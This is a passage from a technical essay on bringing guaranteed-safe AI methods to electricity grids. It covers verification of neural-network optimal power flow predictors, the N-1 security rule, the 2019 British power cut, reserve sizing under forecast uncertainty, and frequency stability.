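Planners sometimes need optimal power flow solutions for tens of thousands of scenarios, and a trained neural network can predict them far faster than a solver can calculate them. Before planners can trust the network itself, a verifier has to bound its worst prediction over every demand in a range. Most of this verification work uses networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is effectively on or off, so finding the worst overload becomes a problem with on-off variables, much like unit commitment. *E-Globe* (2026), a paper on verification methods, points out that this problem is NP-complete.

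Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, obtained the first guarantees of this kind, using the DC model and grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst cases were up to ten times larger than any found in sampled tests and occurred at the edges of the training range. Training the network on a wider range than it would face in use made these worst cases smaller. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, reduced violations by building the physics into the training. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) tackled DC predictors for up to 1,354 buses, with a limit of six hours per problem.

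In the more recent AC version, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained predictors for grids of 57 to 793 buses. The predictors had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units, and every load was between 60% and 100% of nominal. The verifier passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines, and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. The researchers also added the worst-case bound to the training objective, so training reduced it.

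One of their designs predicts the voltage at every bus, from which ordinary algebra gives all the flows. It was at least 6,780 times as fast as a conventional solver. These are its results after the special training, as violations beyond the limit in per-unit terms:

| Buses | Units per layer | Voltage, worst in tests | Voltage, proven bound | Line flow, proven bound | Generator active power, proven bound |
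|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 150 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.12 | 4.66 |

The training reduced the voltage bound for 793 buses from 53.0 to 0.35. That is still too loose to be useful in a control room, where voltage limits usually lie within about 10% of nominal. The true worst case for that network is between 0.05, which occurred in testing, and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all the operating constraints, by which they mean a proven bound on each kind of violation, though only the line-flow bound for 57 buses is zero.

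Even that zero needs qualifying, because the proof covers a state slightly different from the one the grid would settle in. The demand implied by the predicted voltages at each bus does not quite match the demand that the network received as input. The active power at individual loads matched to 98.4% on average for 57 buses, but to only 84.9% for 793 buses. The paper suggests clamping generators to their limits, which is easy but moves the real state further from the predicted one.

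Their other design predicts generator settings, and a power flow solver computes the rest. This guarantees that supply meets demand, but their verifier can't analyze the solver's repeated steps, so it gives no bound on line flows.

All of these bounds also depend on the verifier's code being correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes benchmarks that check AC dispatch predictors for power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltage. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Giraud and colleagues used, won the competition. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong result or left out a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. AI wrote much of the code for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which had no such errors. The organisers list proofs of "safe" verdicts as a longer-term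 goal. Until tools have to produce these proofs, anyone relying on a verdict must trust a large program. Guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to avoid this by using a small separate checker.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) presents a method that checks each answer instead of verifying the neural network. One network predicts a dispatch and another predicts a lower bound on cost, like the £10,800 bound in the two-generator example. Further steps make both predictions valid, so the dispatch can cost more than the cheapest one by at most the difference between its cost and the bound. If that difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, a conventional solver takes over. With a tolerance of 1%, the method was about 925 times as fast as the solver alone on a European model with 9,241 buses.

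That is more than ten times the size of the largest AC grid in the table, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how the neural networks behave in general. But it covers only cost in the DC model. The model penalises line overloads heavily without forbidding them, so an answer within 1% of the cheapest can still overload a line slightly. Klamkin and colleagues note that the method extends to convex nonlinear problems, which would include the second-order cone relaxation. A dispatch from that relaxation would still need to be checked against the full AC equations. For one dispatch at one level of demand, that check is a routine power flow calculation, and a convex restriction could extend the result to nearby levels.

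## The N-1 rule and reliability targets as safety specifications

To allow for equipment failures, operators also require every dispatch plan to meet the *N-1 rule*, which says that a grid of N components must stay within its limits after losing any one component on a defined list. The rule is much older than guaranteed-safe AI and is the closest thing the industry has to a ready-made safety specification.

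### The rule in symbols

Let $u$ be the dispatch plan, $d$ the demand and $C$ the list of failures, with case 0 standing for the intact network. The plan passes if, for every case $c$ in $\{0\} \cup C$,

$$|F_\ell^{c}(u,d)| \le F_\ell^{\max}, \qquad V_i^{\min} \le V_i^{c}(u,d) \le V_i^{\max}, \qquad f^{\min} \le f^{c}(t) \le f^{\max}$$

on every remaining line $\ell$, at every bus $i$ and at every moment $t$. The flows $F$ and voltages $V$ come from the power flow equations with the failed component removed, and $f$ is the frequency. Many standards allow wider limits after a failure than before it.

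The N-1 rule contains no probabilities, so a plan either passes or fails. The specification lists the failures to consider, but the world model has to predict how each one affects the rest of the grid.

Suppose each line in the three-bus triangle has a limit of 250 MW, and bus 1 sends 300 MW to customers at bus 3. The intact network stays within these limits, with 200 MW on the direct line and 100 MW on the detour through bus 2. If the direct line trips, all 300 MW takes the detour and overloads it, and losing either line of the detour overloads the direct line in the same way. Bus 1 can therefore send only 250 MW securely, although the intact network could carry 375 MW. A generator at bus 3 has to supply the other 50 MW. A generator at bus 2 doesn't help, because with the direct line out, its power would share the line from bus 2 to bus 3 with the power from bus 1.

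That answer assumes that the operator does nothing after the failure. Suppose instead that each line can carry 300 MW for 20 minutes before it overheats, and that a generator at bus 3 can start within 10 minutes. The operator could send 300 MW and start the generator only if a line trips. The rule then becomes "for every failure there is a permitted action that brings the grid back within its limits", and the grid must stay within short-term limits until that action takes effect. Whether the secure transfer is 250 or 300 MW depends on which actions the standard permits.

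### Three legal versions

The British version of the N-1 rule is in NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026). The European Union's version is in the European Commission's *Guideline on Electricity Transmission System Operation* (2017). In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) divides the rule among several standards for planning and operation.

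| | Great Britain | European Union | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the list | Single circuits and generating units, the largest loss of supply or demand, and some larger events such as the loss of both circuits on a line | Every single loss of a line, generator or similar element, plus some multiple losses with a common cause | Single losses in operation; planners also study many double failures |
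| Limits | The standard sets voltage ranges and bars overloads, instability and unacceptable frequency | Operators set their own current and voltage limits; the guideline sets frequency targets | Equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits, under each region's method |
| Actions after a failure | Short-term actions against overloads, in some cases including cuts to demand | Remedial actions that the operator has prepared, such as redispatch or switching | Adjustments first, with planned manual cuts to demand as a last resort |

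All three do more than count components. Two circuits often share the same towers, so one lightning strike can disable both, and the British standard treats losing both as a single event. It allows that event to remove up to 1,500 MW of supply capacity, but losing one circuit must not interrupt any supply to a large city. When bad weather makes a double fault much more likely, the permitted loss falls to 300 MW where that is possible without significant expense.

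European operators needn't meet the N-1 rule while preparing and activating remedial actions, or where the consequences would be purely local (unless their country decides otherwise). NERC gives operators at most 30 minutes to correct a violation of the limits that protect a whole interconnection. SONI, the operator in Northern Ireland, cites the European guideline but closely follows the British wording of the rule.

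Much of the British standard is precise enough for a verifier to use. On the 400 kV network, for instance, it normally requires voltages from 95% to 105% of nominal before a fault and from 90% to 105% after it. But somebody would have to turn phrases such as "no significant economic penalty" into numbers before a machine could check them.

### Screening thousands of failures

In the DC model, an operator can check a line failure without solving the network again. If line $k$ trips, the new flow on line $\ell$ is

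$$F_\ell^{(k)} = F_\ell + L_{\ell k} F_k$$

where $L_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$. In the triangle this share is 1, so the detour goes from 100 MW to 100 + 200 = 300 MW. The shares depend on the wiring and not on the dispatch, so a computer can calculate them once and reuse them until the network changes. For 1,000 lines, checking every single failure takes about a million multiplications, which is a fraction of a second's work.

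Screening software then ranks the failures by how badly they load the network and runs the full AC equations on the worst ones. This saves time, but the ranking is a heuristic, and the DC screen misses failures that cause voltage problems while barely changing the active power flows. A verifier that has to issue a proof can skip a failure only if a valid bound, such as one from a relaxation, shows that it is harmless.

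Pairs of failures are harder to guard against than single failures. A thousand components give $1000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs and about 166 million triples. If one AC calculation takes a hundredth of a second, checking the single failures takes ten seconds, the pairs 83 minutes and the triples 19 days. Seventeen processors working in parallel could check the pairs in five minutes, so the bigger obstacle is that securing the grid against every pair would be very expensive. In the triangle, losing the direct line and either line of the detour cuts bus 1 off from bus 3, so no transfer between them is secure against every pair.

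Operators therefore need to know which pairs of failures matter. *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems* replaces enumeration with the optimisation problem of finding the set of $k$ failures with the largest product of joint probability and lost load. This requires a failure probability for each component, which the N-1 rule does not need.

### The power cut of 9 August 2019

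At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, and National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) agree on the main sequence of losses that followed:

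| When | Event | MW lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about a second | Small generators disconnect in response to the voltage disturbance | 150 | 150 |
| | Hornsea 1 wind farm drops from 799 to 62 MW | 737 | 887 |
| | The steam turbine at Little Barford gas power station trips | 244 | 1,131 |
| | More small generators disconnect because frequency is falling too fast | 350 | 1,481 |
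| Over about 30 seconds | An unexplained change in supply or demand | 100 | 1,581 |
| After 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 210 | 1,791 |
| As frequency reaches 49 Hz | Further small generators disconnect (net figure) | 200 | 1,991 |

The operator was holding enough response to cover a loss of 1,000 MW. This stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds, and frequency had recovered to 49.2 Hz when the gas turbine tripped. About 76 seconds after the strike, frequency fell below 48.8 Hz and relays on the local networks began to disconnect customers automatically. Ofgem reported that 892 MW of demand and 1.15 million customers were disconnected, while National Grid ESO reported 931 MW and about 1.1 million customers. Frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes, and all customers had power within 45 minutes.

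Ofgem did not find that the operator had contributed to the outage by failing to meet its requirements. The largest possible single loss that afternoon was 969 MW, from a group of generators near Saltend in Yorkshire, and the operator held response for slightly more than that. The standard did not require it to secure the grid against losing Hornsea and Little Barford at almost the same time.

But the standard did cover the initial event, a fault on a single circuit. After such a fault, it required frequency to stay at or above 49.5 Hz or return there within 60 seconds, and frequency did neither. The operator's plan had passed the N-1 test because the test assumed that large generators would ride through a fault on a line other than their own, as their connection rules require. At Hornsea, the turbine controllers became unstable and shut down two of the farm's three sections. At Little Barford,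 the steam turbine shut down after its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. The specification covered the lightning strike, but the world model was wrong about the strike's effects, so the same plan would have been approved even with a valid proof built on the same assumptions.

Ofgem also found a case in which the grid was arguably insecure before the lightning struck. A fault on both circuits of one line near Saltend would have disconnected the generators there and caused small generators to disconnect too, for a total loss of at least 1,600 MW. Frequency would have dropped below the standard's limit, possibly causing a similar power cut. National Grid ESO said the standard did not require it to count small generators on local networks. Ofgem did not call this a breach, but it kept the operator's interpretation under review and asked for a review of the standard.

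Providers delivered 17% less frequency response than was due within ten seconds, but Ofgem doubted that full delivery would have prevented the disconnections.

As I read them, the two reports do not fit easily with "unlucky N-2 event", the obvious label for the loss of two power stations. National Grid ESO described the two failures as extremely rare and independent, but coincident with the lightning strike. The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* raised the possibility early on that they were connected. Ofgem's preliminary view was that the fault had caused the steam turbine to trip, which gives both failures the same trigger. Whether the failures were independent makes a large difference to the probability. If each station has a 1% chance of tripping after a nearby fault, and the chances are independent, both trip in one fault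 out of 10,000. If the same disturbance tends to upset both, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

### Weighing probability against consequence

The alternative to a fixed list is to weigh each failure by how likely it is and how much harm it does. One common measure is *expected unserved energy*,

$$\text{EUE} = \sum_c p_c E_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of failure $c$ and $E_c$ is the energy that customers would go without.

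In the triangle, keeping to 250 MW means running a generator at bus 3 for the other 50 MW. If its power costs £40 per megawatt-hour more than bus 1's, keeping to the limit costs £2,000 an hour. Suppose each of the three lines fails once a year on average, so the chance of a failure in any hour is about 1 in 2,900. If the operator can respond to a failure by cutting off 50 MW of demand for one hour, the expected unserved energy is 0.017 MWh per hour of operation. At £20,000 per megawatt-hour of lost supply, the expected loss is about £340 an hour. On these numbers the N-1 rule costs more than it saves, and the operator should send the full 300 MW.

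In a storm that makes failures ten times as likely, the expected loss rises to £3,400 an hour and the rule is worth its cost. It is also worth its cost in fair weather if the operator can't cut demand quickly enough. The overloaded line might then trip too and black out all 300 MW for, say, six hours, an expected loss of about £12,300 per hour of operation. The result depends far more on what happens after the first failure, which is harder to estimate, than on how often lines fail.

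The method requires failure rates for each type of equipment in each kind of weather, repair times, the chance that one cause disables several components, and a price for lost supply. Failure rates and repair times can be estimated fairly well from records. NESO takes the probabilities of single losses from recent outage and fault data, but estimates those of simultaneous losses statistically because such losses are complex and rare.

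Operators have been slow to move away from N-1 partly because they lack data, and probably also because of accountability. After a blackout, it is easier for an operator to show that its plan passed the listed tests than to tell a minister that it judged the risk worth taking. Customers at the end of a weak line may also object to a standard based on averages, under which their outages could be considered acceptable. N-1 is also easy to audit, since anyone with the network model can rerun the test.

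The argument for probabilistic targets is that N-1 gives the same weight to a line that fails every year as to one that fails every fifty years, and no weight to events outside its list of contingencies. A probabilistic target is also closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues mean by a specification, which states how likely an acceptable outcome has to be.

### Britain's mixed standard

Britain has used a mixture of the two for frequency since 2020. After the 2019 power cut, the standard gained an annual Frequency Risk and Control Report, in which the operator weighs the risk of large frequency deviations against the cost of preventing them. Once Ofgem approves it, the report determines which events must not cause unacceptable frequency. The operator's assessment has to cover the small generators that an event would disconnect.

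NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) proposed to operate with less inertia and buy 200 MW more of the fast response service Dynamic Containment. NESO estimated that this would save up to £96 million a year. Under the proposal, NESO would keep frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after the loss of any single large unit, but would take no extra measures to secure all simultaneous losses, or all cases in which a fault also disconnects small generators. Securing all of these would double spending on Dynamic Containment and require more capacity than the market has. NESO would therefore still not fully secure the grid against a repeat of the 2019 combination of losses.

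Approval of the policy took more than a year. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) declined to approve it, mainly because NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions. An independent reviewer, Keith Bell, had found the evidence mostly reasonable but too unclear to give confidence in the level of risk. Ofgem also noted the lack of detailed validation and the simplified frequency model. NESO supplied more evidence, and Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved the policy on 28 May 2026.

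The two letters give different values for the central figure, the existing risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz. In December, Ofgem put it at once in 23 years. In May, Ofgem put it at once in 7.3 years and gave once in 23 years as the risk under the new policy. Ofgem does not explain the change, and in the May letter it still repeats that the extra response would only preserve the old level of protection at the lower inertia, which fits the December figure better.

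Experience can't easily settle a disagreement like this. If such falls happen at random, the chance of going seven years without one is 74% when the true rate is once in 23 years and 38% when it is once in 7.3 years, so a clean record would be consistent with either rate.

A verifier can check N-1 for every five-minute plan, but it can't recalculate the probabilities that often. According to Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026), NESO needs about six months to produce a robust risk report, and Ofgem waived the 2026 edition because there wasn't enough time. A guaranteed-safe controller would have to take its list of failures and its reserve requirements from the approved policy, then prove that each plan withstands those failures and meets those requirements.

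## Dispatch when wind, sunshine and demand are uncertain

The proof for the two-generator city assumed that demand would stay between 370 and 390 MW. On a real grid, somebody has to choose that range, as well as ranges for wind and solar output. Wider ranges mean paying for more reserve, but actual values fall outside them less often. This reserve covers forecast errors, which happen all the time. Operators hold separate response for the sudden failures covered by the N-1 rule.

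### Three ways to state the requirement

Let $u$ be the dispatch plan and $\xi$ the forecast errors at every wind farm, solar farm and load. The plan includes a rule for compensating for these errors. Often each generator covers a fixed share of the total error, so one with a 20% share produces 20 MW more when the grid is 100 MW short. Let $h(u,\xi)$ be the largest amount by which the grid exceeds any limit after that correction. The grid is within its limits when $h$ is zero or less.

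*Chance-constrained dispatch* looks for the cheapest plan that stays within limits with a chosen probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[h(u,\xi) \le 0\right] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated risk, such as 5%. The calculation needs a probability distribution for the errors. Most studies assume a Gaussian (bell curve), which turns the requirement into a margin equal to a fixed number of standard deviations.

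*Robust dispatch* uses a set $U$ of possible errors instead of probabilities, and the plan must work for all of them:

$$h(u,\xi) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } \xi \in U.$$

*Distributionally robust dispatch* keeps the probability but admits that nobody knows the true distribution. The plan must meet the target under every distribution $P$ in a set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{D}} P\left[h(u,\xi) \le 0\right] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

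That set might contain every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, or every distribution close to the record of past errors. Brock, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the second kind in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy*. With $S$ independent past errors and a set of radius $r$, they prove that the limits hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon-e^{-rS}$, apart from a correction to the exponent that matters less as $S$ grows. They also prove that no method with the same guarantee finds a cheaper plan.

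The guarantee covers all the limits at once. Many studies bound the risk for each limit separately, which is weaker. If twenty limits each have a 5% risk of being broken, and no two are ever broken at the same time, then one of them is always broken.

Robust dispatch suits a proof checker best, because the checker can confirm that a plan stays within the limits for every error in $U$. If errors fall inside $U$ with probability $1-\epsilon$, the limits hold with at least that probability. But a proof about the plan cannot establish how often errors fall inside $U$, which is a statistical question about weather and people.

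### Britain's reserve in July 2026

According to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), the day-ahead forecast of national demand had a mean absolute error of 813 MW in July. If the errors are Gaussian with zero mean, their standard deviation is $813 \times \sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1,020 MW. Covering the error in one direction 99.9% of the time then takes 3.09 standard deviations of reserve, or about 3.1 GW.

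Large errors are far more common than the Gaussian model predicts. The largest error in July was 4.1 GW. Under that model, an error that large would occur in about 8% of such months, so July alone is weak evidence against it. May is much stronger evidence, because NESO's *May 2026 Monthly Reported Metrics Incentives Report* (2026) gives an average error of 735 MW and a largest error of 5.2 GW, which would occur about once in 40,000 months under the same model.

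The distributionally robust answer goes to the other extreme. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains every distribution with zero mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1,020 MW, Cantelli's inequality gives the reserve as

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}} = 1{,}020 \times 31.6 \approx 32{,}000 \text{ MW}.$$

That is more than the month's highest demand, 31.0 GW. The bound is so large because it allows for absurd cases, such as demand that is 32 MW below forecast nearly always and 32 GW above it in one half-hour out of a thousand. If the distribution is required to have a single peak, the bound is still about 21 GW. Both figures still depend on the Gaussian model, because they use its standard deviation.

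All of these reserves are larger than an operator needs at dispatch, because NESO publishes the forecast between 9 and 10 a.m. the day before, 14 to 39 hours ahead, and errors shrink as delivery approaches. The figures are more relevant to day-ahead unit commitment than to dispatch.

### Guarantees from past errors

Two other methods do not assume a shape for the error distribution. The *scenario approach* takes $N$ past errors and finds the cheapest plan that would have covered all of them. If the reserve is the only decision, it equals the largest error in the record. The probability that this reserve leaves a true risk of shortfall above $\epsilon$ is $(1-\epsilon)^N$, if past and future errors are independent draws from the same distribution.

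Under that assumption, with one error from each of July's 1,488 half-hours, the operator can be 99.9% confident that a reserve of 4.1 GW leaves a risk below 0.46%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% with the same confidence requires 6,905 errors. Plans with more decisions generally need more data, and on-off variables complicate the theory. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) tests guarantees for such problems on a unit commitment case that has 480 decision variables even with only four generators.

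*Conformal prediction* ranks $n$ past errors from smallest to largest and sets the reserve equal to the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. For July and a 0.1% risk, that is again the largest error. The guarantee requires the past errors and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of 1,489 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the reserve is below 0.1%.

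The two methods give the same reserve but measure its risk differently. The conformal figure is an average over all the records that July might have produced. For the one record the operator has, there is a 23% chance that the true risk is above 0.1%. The scenario figure is more useful for a safety case because it limits how misleading that one record can be.

| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee | Reserve |
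|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained | Gaussian errors with zero mean | Covers 99.9% of errors in one direction | 3.1 GW |
| Robust | No error exceeds July's largest | Covers every error in the set | 4.1 GW |
| Scenario approach | Independent errors from one distribution | Covers at least 99.5% of errors, with 99.9% confidence | 4.1 GW |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable errors | Covers the next error with 99.9% probability, averaged over possible records | 4.1 GW |
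| Distributionally robust | Zero mean and known standard deviation, any shape | Covers 99.9% of errors in one direction | 32 GW |

### Errors that persist for hours

Successive forecast errors are correlated, since a forecast that misses a bank of cloud at noon will usually still be wrong at half past twelve. In NESO's daily figures, the error averaged 1,601 MW on 5 July, but a daily average would almost never reach 1,100 MW if half-hourly errors were independent and Gaussian.

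So July contains far fewer than 1,488 independent errors. If each day counts as one, there are 31, and the scenario approach establishes only, with 99.9% confidence, that 4.1 GW is too little on fewer than 20% of days. Collecting 6,905 independent days would take 19 years, during which the grid would change greatly.

Accounting for correlation between forecast errors can raise or lower the calculated reserve. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), simulations that treated successive errors as independent produced larger swings than the real load, which led to too much reserve. That reserve fell short 3.3% of the time, against a target of 10%. Simulations that kept the time pattern of past errors led to about a fifth less reserve, which fell short 7.6% of the time.

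For a battery, by contrast, the danger is successive errors in the same direction, which keep draining it. With July's standard deviation for each half-hour, the energy error over four hours has a standard deviation of about 1,400 MWh if the half-hourly errors are independent and about 4,100 MWh if they are perfectly correlated.

### How the methods perform on recorded forecasts

Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam (2025), in *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation*, tested chance-constrained dispatch on a 118-bus network, allowing each limit a 5% chance of being broken. With synthetic Gaussian errors, even the worst limit was broken less than 5% of the time. With synthetic errors that had very heavy tails, dispatch based on the usual way of fitting the distribution broke the worst limit about 20% of the time. Their method, which fits only the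 combinations of errors that affect each limit, reduced this to just under 10%, but the rate was higher on 15 days of real European wind errors. The optimisation was the same each time, so the failures came from the fitted distribution.

Conformal methods came closer to their targets. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, scheduled a 73-bus test network 15 minutes ahead, using the wind data supplied with that network. Neural networks predicted a set of likely outputs for four wind farms, and robust dispatch chose a plan meant to keep the network within its limits for every output in the set. When conformal prediction sized the set to contain the actual output 95% of the time, one version of the method kept within all limits 98.5% of the time, because a plan often keeps the network within its limits even when the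 actual output falls outside the set. When the same set was sized by whether the limits held, the figure was 96.2% and the cost was 5.4% lower. With this second approach, raising the target from 90% to 95% added 3.5% to the cost.

A cheaper version with a differently shaped set reached 94.4%, short of the 95% target. The shortfall could be chance, but the test data came later than the calibration data, so the two were only approximately exchangeable. A few cases also needed relaxed limits, which the proof does not allow for.

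The shape of the set can greatly affect how much reserve is needed. In *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Shen, Chao and colleagues (2026) trained the shape to reduce dispatch costs on a 118-bus network. Reserve fell from 1,572 to 977 MW and total cost by 4.8%, while the set still contained 97.0% of errors against a target of 95%. Those errors were synthetic, though calibrated to German and American data.

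The longest test on real forecasts is in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026), which used two years of day-ahead forecasts from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. A machine-learning model, retrained every month, set upward and downward reserves meant to cover 90% of forecast errors, but they covered 85.8%. Most of the misses were in the dangerous direction, with demand higher or renewable output lower than forecast.

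Their remedy adjusts the reserve according to its own record. For each direction $j$, it keeps a working risk level $\alpha^j$, and after each day $d$ it applies

$$\alpha^j_{d+2} = \alpha^j_{d+1} + 0.005\,(0.05 - M^j_d),$$

where $M^j_d$ is the share of hours in which the reserve was too small. Too many misses lower $\alpha^j$, which raises the reserve. This reduced the misses to 4.6% downward and 4.9% upward, for 14% more reserve on average (8,571 MW instead of 7,535 MW).

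The guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even if they are not independent or exchangeable. If $\alpha^j$ starts at 5%, the formula limits the average miss rate over the two years to about 6.6% in each direction. But the proof allows the required reserve to become unlimited after a long run of misses, and no operator can buy unlimited reserve. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the reserve could fall short on every very hot day if it rarely did so on mild ones. The test left out the network, equipment failures and prices.

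Distributionally robust methods cost more than conventional ones in ordinary conditions but less when conditions change. In a small unit commitment example in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026), the robust version cost 32% more than a conventional one in the ordinary case and 21% less after demand had shifted. In tests on a 118-bus network with a year of real wind and solar forecast errors, the method in *Using affine policies to reformulate two-stage Wasserstein distributionally robust linear programs* (2023) had the lowest average cost of those compared, except when it had the fewest days of data to learn from.

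None of these methods can determine how much risk to accept. Energinet, the Danish grid operator, uses a 90% reliability requirement for reserves. *Refinement of Reliability Grid Codes in the Provision of Ancillary Services* (2026) calculates that choosing the level by weighing costs against shortfalls could save up to 14%, depending on the penalty for a shortfall. Setting that penalty is a policy decision, as is setting the probabilistic reliability targets in grid standards.

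### What better forecasts could save

Better forecasts reduce the reserve needed under every method. July demand forecast errors averaged 525 MW over the previous five years. Returning to that level would cut the reserve calculated with the Gaussian method from 3.1 to 2.0 GW.

AI might achieve this, but NESO's monthly figures do not separate AI forecasts from others. Its wind forecasts have improved, with an average error of 3.2% of capacity in July against a five-year average of 4.3%. Its demand forecasts have got worse, and solar power is the largest influence. Panels on local networks reduce the demand that NESO sees, so errors in forecasting sunshine cause errors in forecasting demand. NESO is rebuilding its demand models with machine learning, but problems with moving its IT systems delayed the release from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. NESO also says in its May report that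 AI models in general "struggle to cope with changing conditions", which fits the Texas results.

### When one cause spoils many forecasts

Several problems often coincided on NESO's worst days. The three worst days for demand forecasts in May fell during a half-term holiday with record heat, when people changed their habits. On the worst of the three, the wind forecast was also wrong. On 5 July, solar forecast errors coincided with IT faults. For 22 July, NESO blamed the weather forecast, unusual heat and IT problems.

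Independent forecast errors partly cancel, so they require much less reserve than errors that occur together. Suppose demand, wind and solar errors are Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1 GW. If they are independent, covering the combined shortfall 99.9% of the time takes 5.4 GW of reserve. If one cause drives all three in the same direction, it takes 9.3 GW. In *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026) assume independence because the correlations in their New York test data are close to zero, though they suggest relaxing the assumption where weather links the errors. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary days, but the average correlation can be near zero even if all three errors are large together on a few days.

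A heatwave undermines each guarantee. A chance constraint fitted to ordinary days uses the wrong distribution, and a robust set based on those days may be too small. The scenario approach needs independent samples, but the 336 half-hours in a week of extreme heat are closer to one independent sample than to 336. Conformal prediction assumes that new errors are exchangeable with those in the calibration record, but errors during a heatwave tend to be larger. Grouping past days by temperature would help, except at record temperatures, for which there are no comparable past days.

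Distributionally robust dispatch offers some protection against events absent from the record. In Brock and colleagues' version, a radius of 0.03 includes distributions in which such events happen up to 3% of the time. That may be a fair allowance for heatwaves over a year, but during a heatwave the probability of those conditions is 100%, so a plan that meets its yearly target can still fail every afternoon for a week. The Texas rule adapts, but one day's results first affect the reserve two days later, too late for the start of a heatwave.

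Faults in the forecasting system are easier to notice. A runtime monitor can detect that a forecast is late, or that the temperature is outside the range in the calibration data, and switch to the backup plan. But if the power stations that provide the backup plan's extra reserve take hours to start, the operator must have started them before the fault.

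## Frequency stability when little rotating mass is connected

Reserve that takes a minute or more to arrive can't help in the first seconds after a large power station fails. The grid's response in those seconds depends on which machines were already turning, which the commitment plan also determines. On a windy Sunday, when much of the power comes from wind farms with no natural inertia, a plan can meet demand cheaply and still leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of its largest generator.

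### The swing equation for a whole grid

The energy in a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed. If the machines on a grid together store energy $E$ at the nominal frequency $f_0$, they store $E f^2/f_0^2$ at frequency $f$. That energy changes only when the power their turbines supply, $P_m$, differs from the power the grid takes out, $P_e$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{E f^2}{f_0^2}\right) = P_m - P_e.$$

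The left side equals $(2Ef/f_0^2)\,df/dt$. Frequency rarely strays more than 2% from nominal, so replacing $f$ with $f_0$ changes little and gives the *swing equation*:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,(P_m - P_e)}{2E}.$$

Engineers usually state $E$ in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), equivalent to gigawatt-seconds. If a 50 Hz grid with 200 GVA·s loses 1,800 MW, frequency starts to fall at $50 \times 1.8 / 400 = 0.225$ Hz per second. With 120 GVA·s, it starts to fall at 0.375 Hz per second.

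The equation treats the whole grid as one machine, but the machines nearest the failed generator slow down first and then swing against the others for a few seconds. The equation also ignores that many motors draw less power as they slow, which makes frequency fall a little less quickly. Ignoring the motors therefore errs on the side of caution, but ignoring location can understate the risk, because frequency near the failure can fall faster than the average and protection equipment there reacts to the local rate.

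### How far frequency falls

Suppose replacement power rises steadily from zero to the full loss $\Delta P$ over $T$ seconds. After $t$ seconds the shortfall is $\Delta P(1 - t/T)$. Putting this into the swing equation and integrating gives a drop of

$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}\left(t - \frac{t^2}{2T}\right).$$

Frequency stops falling when the shortfall reaches zero, at $t = T$, so the largest drop is

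$$\Delta f = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P\,T}{4E}.$$

For a loss of 1,800 MW at 50 Hz:

| Stored energy (GVA·s) | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Largest drop, one-second ramp (Hz) | Largest drop, ten-second ramp (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
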